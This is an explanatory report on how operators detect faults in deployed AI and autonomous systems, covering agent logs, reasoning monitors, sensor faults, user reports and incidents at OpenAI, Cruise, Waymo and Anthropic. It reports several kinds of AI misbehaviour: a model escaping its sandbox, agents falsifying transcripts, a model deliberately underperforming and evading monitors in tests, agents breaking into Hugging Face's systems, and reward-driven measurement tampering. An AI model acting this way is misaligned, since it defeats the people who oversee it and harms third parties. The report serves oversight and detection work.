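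Another incident suggests how much time a near-live check may have. OpenAI staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which called for a submission to the website GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. A monitor that recognised the early attempts could have stopped it before it succeeded. OpenAI closed the submission afterwards, but too late to stop other participants in the benchmark from seeing it and using its method.

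Repeatedly checking the whole sequence takes more computing than checking each action once. If a monitor rereads the full history after each of 200 actions, it processes 20,100 actions in total (1 + 2 + … + 200). Rereading it after every 20th action reduces the total to 1,100, but harmful behaviour may continue for up to 20 actions before the next check. An operator can combine quick checks of risky individual actions with periodic checks of the full history.

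The log must also be accurate. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, for example by making it appear that they had run a different command. All the falsification was small in scale. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. An operator can check for falsification by comparing the log with a second record that the agent can't alter, such as a log of network connections.

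### Reasoning text as a signal

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can reveal what an agent intends to do before it acts. The model that split the token, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that it was avoiding the scanner. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

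On 3 September 2026, OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests, it went undetected when it deliberately underperformed, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

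These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion may therefore be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI's other tests indicate that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

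But some of that reassuring evidence is harder to interpret when a model is less monitorable. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The simplest explanation is that Astra misbehaved half as often, but if the grader relied on reasoning text, it may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. A fall in its sensitivity from 80% to 40% would halve the number of correct flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. Distinguishing these explanations requires an estimate of the grader's sensitivity for each model. OpenAI cautioned in a later update to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

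Suspicious reasoning is still a good reason to investigate, but innocent-looking reasoning is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Operators therefore also need to check what the agent did, such as which files it changed and which outside services it contacted.

### Privacy and visibility

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and families, and an agent may have access to their email. Stored conversations can leak, and human review lets more people read them. Protecting users from these risks usually reduces what the operator can learn.

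For Deployment Simulation, OpenAI automatically removed identifying information and analysed only ChatGPT traffic from users who allow the company to use their data. Users who refuse may differ from those who agree, so a fault that mainly affects them could go unnoticed. Removing a name also doesn't hide a user's identity if other details in the conversation reveal it. Once a conversation is no longer linked to an account, the operator can't warn a user who received dangerous advice.

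Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, lets analysts study groups of conversations without reading individual ones. A language model summarises each conversation without private details. Software then groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and Clio discards groups that are too small. It therefore suits broad patterns better than rare harms. If the minimum group size were 100 people, for example, a fault that affected 40 would not appear in the results. Anthropic has since used Clio's approach to research how people use Claude at work.

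An operator that deletes conversations after 30 days limits the damage from a leak, but it can destroy the evidence needed to check a late complaint. Jake Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot 86 days after the chatbot's answer, so an airline with a 30-day limit would have had no record of its own to compare with the screenshot.

A reasonable compromise is to let automated graders process all conversations, give analysts only grouped results, and let reviewers open individual conversations when a flag is serious enough to justify the intrusion, which is more likely for possible medical harm than for an unfriendly tone. The operator can keep account details separately, under stricter access rules, in case it has to contact someone.

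Outside researchers usually can't see private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) consider whether conversations that people have made public could help fill this gap.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The table summarises the unusually detailed record in OpenAI's technical report of who noticed the problem and when. The incident did not test the checks on ChatGPT, because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities.

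| Date (2026) | Who noticed what | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no halt |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network, and staff traced it to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an internal software server failed, an alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
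| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed a security incident | On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files left by its agents, and the two companies compared evidence | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and blocked the test completely |
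| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came more than eight days later, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. The alert concerned later activity inside OpenAI, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents a day after the alert. It reported shutting down all work with the family of models mainly responsible by 23 July, but it found another copy still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

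METR mainly investigated the period 7–13 July and confirmed that the attack began on 11 July. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A monitor that examined each agent separately could have missed the extent of their cooperation. METR's remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of who noticed what inside the company comes only from OpenAI.

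Much of the delay came from decisions made after earlier alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. On 27 June, staff correctly traced the alert to the test but let it continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed, although another team had seen an agent using one in May. The repairs of 5 and 6 July did not contain the agents, which were back on the internet on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.

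OpenAI had mostly monitored reasoning text from internal coding work, not from research runs like this one. It has since extended the monitoring and claims that the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this claim after studying the attack, and METR did not check it.

An earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false are expected to pause the activity. The responders established on 27 June that the alert was real, so under this rule they would have paused the test two weeks before the attack. Pausing a test also causes relatively little disruption, because no customers are waiting for its results.

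## When can sensor readings be trusted?

A driverless car's log records only what its sensors picked up, which may differ from what was on the street, while a chatbot's log can record everything the chatbot received and wrote. Sensors are still the fastest feedback channel for a physical system. A car measures distances with cameras, radar and lidar (which uses laser pulses), a warehouse robot measures the force of its grip, and a glucose monitor estimates a patient's blood sugar every few minutes. The system can respond to these readings without waiting for a person to notice a problem, but it can also act on a wrong reading before anyone can step in.

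### How sensors go wrong

| Fault | What happens | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Readings scatter around the true value | Repeated readings of something that hasn't changed |
| Bias | Readings are wrong by a steady amount in one direction | Comparison with an accurate reference |
| Slow loss of calibration | The error grows over weeks or months | Regular comparison with a reference |
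| Frozen value | The sensor keeps sending the same number | Missing noise, or no change when the system moves |
| Blocked view | Dirt, glare or another object hides part of the scene | Another sensor with a different view |
| Late timestamp | The reading describes an earlier moment than its label indicates | Synchronised clocks, or a test with a known movement |

Averaging many readings reduces noise but not bias. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, tend to read too high in people with darker skin. Averaging ten readings won't correct this error, but a blood test can reveal it.

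A sensor can also work perfectly and have a blocked view. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and into the path of a Waymo driverless taxi. In a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries. Better calibration would not have let the car see through the SUV, but driving more slowly near a school would have given it more time to react.

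Timing errors matter because the system keeps moving after a reading is taken. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) moves 3 metres in 0.2 seconds, so a position reading that old is 3 metres out. If the timestamp is correct, the software can correct most of this error by multiplying the car's speed by the reading's age. Even if the car has been braking at 5 metres per second squared, the corrected position is only 0.1 metres out. But if the software timestamps the reading when it arrives, it treats the reading as new and the whole 3-metre error remains. Old readings can also make steering or braking overshoot, as they did with the moderation filter.

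### Testing a reading against a prediction

Engineers can detect many sensor faults by predicting each reading and checking how far the actual reading is from the prediction. In an invented example, a car approaches a parked truck at 15 metres per second, and the car's radar measures the distance to the truck ten times a second.

1. Predict the next reading. The car's other sensors place the truck 60 metres ahead. The car covers 1.5 metres between readings, so the radar should next show 58.5 metres.
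2. Compare. The radar shows 58.9 metres. The difference of 0.4 metres is called the residual.
3. Scale the residual by its expected spread. If the typical error is 0.3 metres for the prediction and 0.4 metres for the radar, and the two errors are independent, the spread is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5 metres. The residual is 0.8 times the spread, which is normal.
4. Raise an alarm if large residuals persist.

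Because readings arrive so often, an alarm should require several large residuals in a row. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a healthy radar will produce a residual of at least three standard deviations in 0.27% of readings. At ten readings a second, that is a false alarm every 37 seconds on average. Requiring three such residuals in a row reduces this to about one false alarm in two months of continuous driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving around the clock would still have about 50 a day, and probably more, because rain can disturb many readings in a row.

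If the radar freezes at 60 metres, the next three residuals are 1.5, 3 and 4.5 metres, or three, six and nine times the spread, and the alarm goes off within 0.3 seconds. A steady bias of 0.25 metres, half the spread, would rarely set it off. Averaging 100 residuals shrinks the noise to a tenth of the spread, which makes the bias five times as large as the noise, but collecting them takes ten seconds. The CUSUM procedure can also detect such a bias, without a fixed averaging period.

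When a sensor is tested by comparing its readings with predictions, the predictions have to come from another source. If a car predicted each radar reading from the previous one, a steady bias would appear in both and cancel out. A frozen radar also passes the test while the car is stopped at a traffic light, because an unchanged distance is then the correct prediction, and the only clue may be that the readings contain no noise.

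An alarm shows that the prediction and the reading disagree, but not which one is wrong. If the truck drives away, the residuals grow just as they would with a faulty radar. The evidence needed to distinguish the two cases usually comes from a second sensor.

### Two sensors and their shared causes

Suppose that two sensors each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together once in a million uses (0.001 × 0.001). If a tenth of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both, the joint failure rate is about

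0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or once in 10,000 uses. The shared tenth makes joint failures about 100 times as frequent, and adding a third sensor of the same type barely helps if the same causes disable it too.

Fog, a power cut, a wrong clock or a faulty software update can affect several sensors at once. Sensors that work on different principles share fewer causes of error. In a car, for example, radar works better than a camera in darkness and fog, but a camera can detect that a traffic light is red. Both still depend on the car's power supply and often on the same computer.

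Operators also have to decide what the system does when its sensors disagree. With three sensors, it can follow the majority, but this fails if mud covers two of three cameras. A car could instead brake whenever either of two sensors reports an obstacle. It would then miss fewer obstacles, but if each sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there once in 1,000 uses, the car would brake unnecessarily about once in 500 uses.

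Testing rarely proves that failures are independent. By the rule of three, an operator needs about 30,000 uses without a joint failure to be 95% confident that joint failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, and about three million for one in a million.

### The Cruise collision

A car can misinterpret an event even when its sensors are working. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi also hit her, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

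Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent determined that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The software lost track of her after the impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that her feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on the left side until the taxi stopped. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

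It also classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi kept moving because it failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Exponent found no problems with the sensors or the vehicle's maintenance.

A residual test on the camera would therefore have detected no fault. The same test might have worked on the software's conclusions. The taxi had been tracking a person, lost track of her around the moment of a collision, and had no evidence that she had walked away. A rule that kept the car stationary after any such disappearance would probably have prevented the dragging, though it would also have blocked some lanes needlessly. It is unknown how well such a rule would work in ordinary traffic. Outsiders also can't check Exponent's full reasoning, because the public version of its analysis is redacted (Koopman,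 2024).

The recordings did not reach everyone who needed them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the department said the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. The department also claimed, in Luu's summary, that the video Cruise played showed only part of the accident.

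### Waymo and the school buses

Cameras outside the car provided much of the evidence in a later case. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In 2024, the Austin school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch any driver who broke this law. Software picks out likely violations, staff at the contractor BusPatrol filter the footage, and the district's police decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026).

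Cameras had recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses in Austin, but nobody had recognised the violations as a pattern before the school district's police reviewed the footage. The police had heard nothing about Waymo's cars from bus drivers. They reviewed the footage after a Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A media report of the Atlanta incident also prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

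Waymo's own monitoring found its first known case on 22 September too, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In October, Waymo's engineers traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how they predicted what other road users would do, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could now classify itself as an obstruction and drive on. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

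The number of violations after a fix depends on which date is used for the fix. Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five came after a letter of 5 November in which, according to the district, Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates weren't working. But Waymo was still installing the fix on 14 November, the date of the last violation, so the five cars may have been running the old software.

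Later violations are stronger evidence. The district's total reached 24 by mid-January.

| Period | Violations | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 4 November 2025 | 14 | Not yet released |
| 5 to 17 November | 5 | On a growing share of cars |
| 18 November to 12 January 2026 | 5 | On all affected cars |

The first of the last five violations is known only from a citation on 1 December, reported in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), so it could have happened a little earlier. The totals also vary slightly; Blad gives 23 at the end of January.

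These counts show that the problem continued, but not whether it became rarer. Fourteen violations in 11 weeks is about 1.3 a week. If the last period had about five school weeks after holidays, we would expect roughly seven violations at the old rate, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about a third of the time. Testing Waymo's claim of a "material improvement" requires the number of times its cars met a stopped bus. NHTSA requested that number on 3 December in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident.

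Waymo's fix may have removed only one of several causes. The company linked 12 citations to the August release, which leaves at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations unexplained. Atlanta's schools had recorded violations since May, before that release.

An incident on 12 January had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Stopping and checking with the assistant was correct, but a single mistaken answer overrode what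 the car had already detected.

The district had asked Waymo to suspend its service during school-run hours until it could guarantee compliance. This would have protected children whatever the cause, but Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused. It pointed out that none of the incidents had led to a collision and that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Austin's police countered that about 98% of vehicle owners cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, which owns a whole fleet, but a fault in shared software will recur in every car until the company corrects it, whereas citing one human driver doesn't change how others drive.

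In early December the district provided seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, but more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. The remedy was the November update, so the later violations are not evidence that a second fix failed.

The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo reported that the fix was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

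### When a system can change the reading

Waymo's software had no control over the cameras on the buses, but some AI systems can alter the measurements that people use to judge them. Measurement tampering happens when a system manipulates those measurements so that it appears to have achieved the desired outcome when it has not.

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its owners can't enter the vault, so they watch through a camera and train the system to keep the diamond in view. The system could lock out thieves, or it could put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. Suppose the camera shows a diamond on 95% of nights if the system locks out thieves, and on 99% if it uses the photograph. Training that rewards only the camera image will favour the photograph, even if a thief has taken the diamond. This doesn't require any intent to deceive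 on the system's part.

The usual tests for sensor faults are weak against tampering. A residual test detects unexpected readings, but a photograph placed in front of a camera shows what the owners expect to see. A second camera helps only if the system can't fool it too. If training rewards the system for good readings from both cameras, it also rewards fooling both, so both can fail for the same reason.

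*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) tested whether other methods could detect such cases. It provides four text-based data sets in which each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A language model learns to predict the measurements. The detection method must then separate real successes from tampering among the examples in which every measurement is positive. Since the measurements are the same in both cases, the method has to find some other difference, for instance in the model's internal activity. The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the data sets but fell short of the maximum possible performance.

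These 2023 results are a starting point, but they provide little evidence of how often a deployed system would tamper. The paper used ready-made examples and left for future work both training an AI system to act and measuring its success directly. The falsified transcripts METR found in 2026 are evidence that agents can alter records on their own, but they don't show how well the 2023 methods would detect such changes.

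The most dependable defence is a measurement that the system can't influence. The vault's owners could send someone to open the door on randomly chosen nights. If the system tampers on 5% of nights, 30 inspections have a 79% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.95³⁰). The system must not be able to predict the inspections, or it could tamper only on the other nights. For a programming agent, the operator can keep some tests on a separate machine that the agent can't read or change.

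## What do user reports reveal, and how late?

A user can report a fault that nobody thought to measure, as Jake Moffatt did when he sent Air Canada his screenshot. But most faults go unreported, and the reports that arrive are often late, vague or wrong about the cause.

Engineers can start investigating from a complaint because it describes what went wrong, for example that a chatbot promised a refund which the airline then refused. A rating, such as a thumbs-down, records only that the user disliked an answer, so on its own it gives them very little to investigate.

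### Where reports get lost

Some faults are invisible to the people they harm. A job applicant whom a screening model ranks too low gets the same rejection letter as every other rejected applicant.

People also overlook visible faults. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. Each task had three requirements, and two of every three answers from the assistant broke one of them. For example, one task required installation within a week, but the assistant recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. When the assistant answered without first asking questions, participants later recalled noticing 50% of these faults. They named 38% of them when they requested changes, and accepted 39% of the faulty answers unchanged.

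Everyday users probably notice fewer faults than the participants did, because the participants had the requirements on screen and were told to check the answers against them. The researchers also explained each fault before participants said whether they had noticed it, so some may have reported noticing faults they had missed. Factual errors were harder to spot than broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified the broken requirement and only one identified the factual error.

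Many people who notice a fault don't report it. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they did when a chatbot went wrong. The participants reworded the request, started a new chat, tried another company's model or did the work themselves, and some inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback. People who do object often tell the chatbot instead of the company. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis that found feedback in about 4% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations. An operator learns of this feedback only if it searches its logs.

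Developers at Google expressed dissatisfaction in conversation more often than they used feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 of them, who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. They clicked thumbs up or down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations, while a language model detected negative wording in about 7% of turns. Written complaints take more effort than a click, so they are presumably even rarer than clicks. Developers who later stopped using the assistant tended to be more negative beforehand, but the correlation was weak (0.15), so an operator can't assume that everyone who leaves was dissatisfied.

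Sometimes no user is watching when an AI system's output gets worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a Claude Code user who pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but can go unnoticed in an automated pipeline until three tasks later.

A report must also be specific enough for an engineer to reproduce the fault. Several of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed could tell an answer was wrong but struggled to explain why. Even software developers leave out essentials. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Among reports with no known AI involvement, 38% lacked adequate steps for reproducing the fault and 43% didn't make clear what should have happened. Where maintainers reached a verdict, they confirmed 45% of the reports that came from ordinary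 use and 79% of those that came from reading the source code. Most of the software in these projects was conventional. A chatbot's faults are harder to reproduce because its answers vary.

A well-written report is no longer a sign that its author has seen the fault. The share of reports with known or suspected AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. These reports were more complete than others from the same project and quarter, but maintainers confirmed them no more often. Maintainers were more likely to confirm reports whose authors had used AI to reproduce the fault, while using AI to write the text made no clear difference.

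Staff then have to sort the reports. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,536 closed bug reports about Claude Code and removed duplicates, tests, reports about obsolete versions and reports that described no real defect, leaving 2,343. Merging duplicates makes sense, but the operator should still count them, because the number of separate people reporting a fault is evidence of how far it has spread. Zhang and colleagues also note that users rarely report a model's wrong answers as bugs. Across the three programming agents they studied, the most common symptoms were connection errors, terminal problems and failed commands, so a bug tracker mainly covers the software around the model.

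The volume of complaints also depends on who is complaining. One well-known developer can prompt hundreds of others to post, while thousands of casual users stay silent. Some complaints express a personal preference, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a language model sorted negative feedback from real conversations and classified only 48% of it as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

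Together, these losses can leave engineers with few usable reports. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same wrong answer. If half of them notice and one in 50 of those complains, the operator gets ten reports. If 38% of those reports lack steps for reproducing the fault, engineers can use about six.

### When a fault stands out from ordinary complaints

Ten reports are easy to miss among the complaints a large service receives every day. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service handles a million requests a day and users normally report 0.1% of them. That makes 1,000 reports a day, a count that varies by about 100 from day to day. Users report 1% of faulty answers.

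Suppose a system handles a million requests a day and normally receives 1,000 user reports. If a fault spoils 0.8% of requests, those 8,000 answers lead to 80 reports instead of the usual eight. The daily total rises by 72, to 1,072, which looks like an ordinary day. If the fault spoils 16% of requests, the total rises by 1,440 and more than doubles.

Averaging the counts over about 12 days would usually reveal even the smaller rise if the daily swings were independent, but they often aren't, because a product launch or a news story can raise complaints for a week. Counting reports separately for each group of servers would reveal it much sooner, as it does with graded outputs. If one group of servers produced all 8,000 faulty answers and no others, reports about that group would rise from eight to 80 on the first day.

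### Three faults in Claude, August–September 2025

The 0.8% and 16% shares again come from Claude's routing fault, which began on 5 August 2025. Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations, which made the answers worse.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing fault begins, in about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
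| Early August | Some users complain of worse answers |
| 25–26 August | Two more faults arrive with new software |
| 29 August | A routine change in load balancing sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the change behind the second fault |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a fix for the routing fault and reverses the change behind the third fault for its Haiku 3.5 model |
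| 12 September | Anthropic reverses that change for Opus 3 as well |
| 16–18 September | The routing fix finishes reaching all platforms |

The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third came from a change in how the models choose each token. The change exposed a bug in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for the chips, and this bug sometimes made the system discard the most likely token.

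Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation and opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the routing fault began. Its release process already included benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and trials on small groups of users, but its evaluations didn't show the decline users described. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still finish test tasks. The company also acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

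Privacy limits also slowed the engineers. Anthropic restricts when its staff can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers could therefore learn of a problem from a complaint on a public forum without being able to examine the conversation behind it. Anthropic promised to build tools for investigating such complaints while protecting privacy.

The reports were contradictory because the faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Because routing was "sticky", later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a long run of bad answers while others had none. On Amazon's cloud service, the routing fault never affected more than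 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same request could work once and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic never managed to reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. Acting immediately was sensible, since the reversal had little downside and waiting for proof would have left users exposed to a possible bug.

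The public log of the incident, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), begins on 9 September, 35 days after the first fault. Its first entry lists the routing fault as ending on 4 September, the day Anthropic deployed the fix. But the fix did not reach all of the company's own platform until 16 September, so some requests may still have been misrouted after the log described the issue as resolved.

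### Three changes to Claude Code, March–April 2026

Half a year later, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The models had not changed, and companies that used them directly through Anthropic's API noticed no difference.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Why earlier checks didn't stop it |
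|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Tests showed a slight loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted for faster answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | The bug appeared only after an hour's inactivity, and other changes hid it from staff |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | The first set of evaluations showed no loss |

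Anthropic began investigating in early March, but its staff couldn't reproduce the problems in their own use of the product. Many were running a version for testing new features instead of the public one. An internal experiment with message queues also made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displays its reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

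Engineers found the problem with the limit on reply length through a more systematic search. They removed lines from Claude Code's instructions to measure the effect of each one, and one of their broader evaluations showed the 3% drop for two models.

The lower reasoning effort raised a different problem, because Anthropic knew about the change and had announced it in the product. After the first complaints, it made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the new default. That was weak evidence that they were satisfied, since people often leave defaults alone. One commenter on the forum Hacker News hadn't realised the default had changed until the output got much worse, and estimated that they had lost a day's work as a result.

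The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD. Her published analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, containing 234,760 tool calls, showed the agent increasingly editing code before studying it. She also used a script to count the times Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that this count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

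Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny, thanking the author but disputing part of the analysis. Claude Code had recently stopped showing its reasoning to users, so the saved sessions no longer contained it, and an analyst could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He attributed the rest mainly to two deliberate changes in settings, including the lower effort. When others replied that the agent was rushing its work even at high effort, he asked them to file a report from inside the product and post its ID so his team could check whether this was a bug or normal variation.

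Both sides were partly right. InfoQ notes that the symptoms in Laurenzo's report closely match the three causes Anthropic later identified, although the company's account doesn't confirm all of her claims. Users can seldom see the cause of the symptoms they observe. Many suspected that Anthropic was secretly weakening Claude to save computing power, which the company denied. Laurenzo's analysis was possible only because her team had kept old session logs. Claude Code deletes these after a few weeks by default, according to a commenter who claimed to have written the report, so most users had only their memory as a baseline.

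Another explanation was that Claude hadn't changed and users had grown used to it. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned this theory on 16 April, after two of the three changes had begun and ended. The dates of complaints can help to test it, because growing expectations should raise complaints gradually among all long-standing users, while a faulty release should cause a sudden rise among the people who received it. That pattern is harder to see when releases overlap, as they did here.

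Users were angry about Anthropic's response as well as the faults. Nolan reports that some felt "gaslit" and that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed Anthropic's explanation but called the month's wait for it "crummy". His team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which came from one evaluation of one of the three changes. Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency and pointed to its detailed account of the causes. If a company blames users' settings too early, people who expect that answer may stop reporting faults.

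### What recurred, and what the reports added

The two cases followed a similar course, although Anthropic began investigating much sooner in the second.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fault or change | 5 August | 4 March |
| Investigation begins | Late August | Early March |
| Last known remedy complete | 18 September | 20 April |
| Detailed public explanation | 17 September | 23 April |
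| Days from first fault to last remedy | 44 | 47 |

The earlier start didn't shorten the episode, partly because Anthropic released the third change six weeks after the first. Slow recognition of a problem was also only part of the delay in 2026. The company knew from the start that it had lowered the reasoning effort, but decided this was a mistake only after 34 days of complaints.

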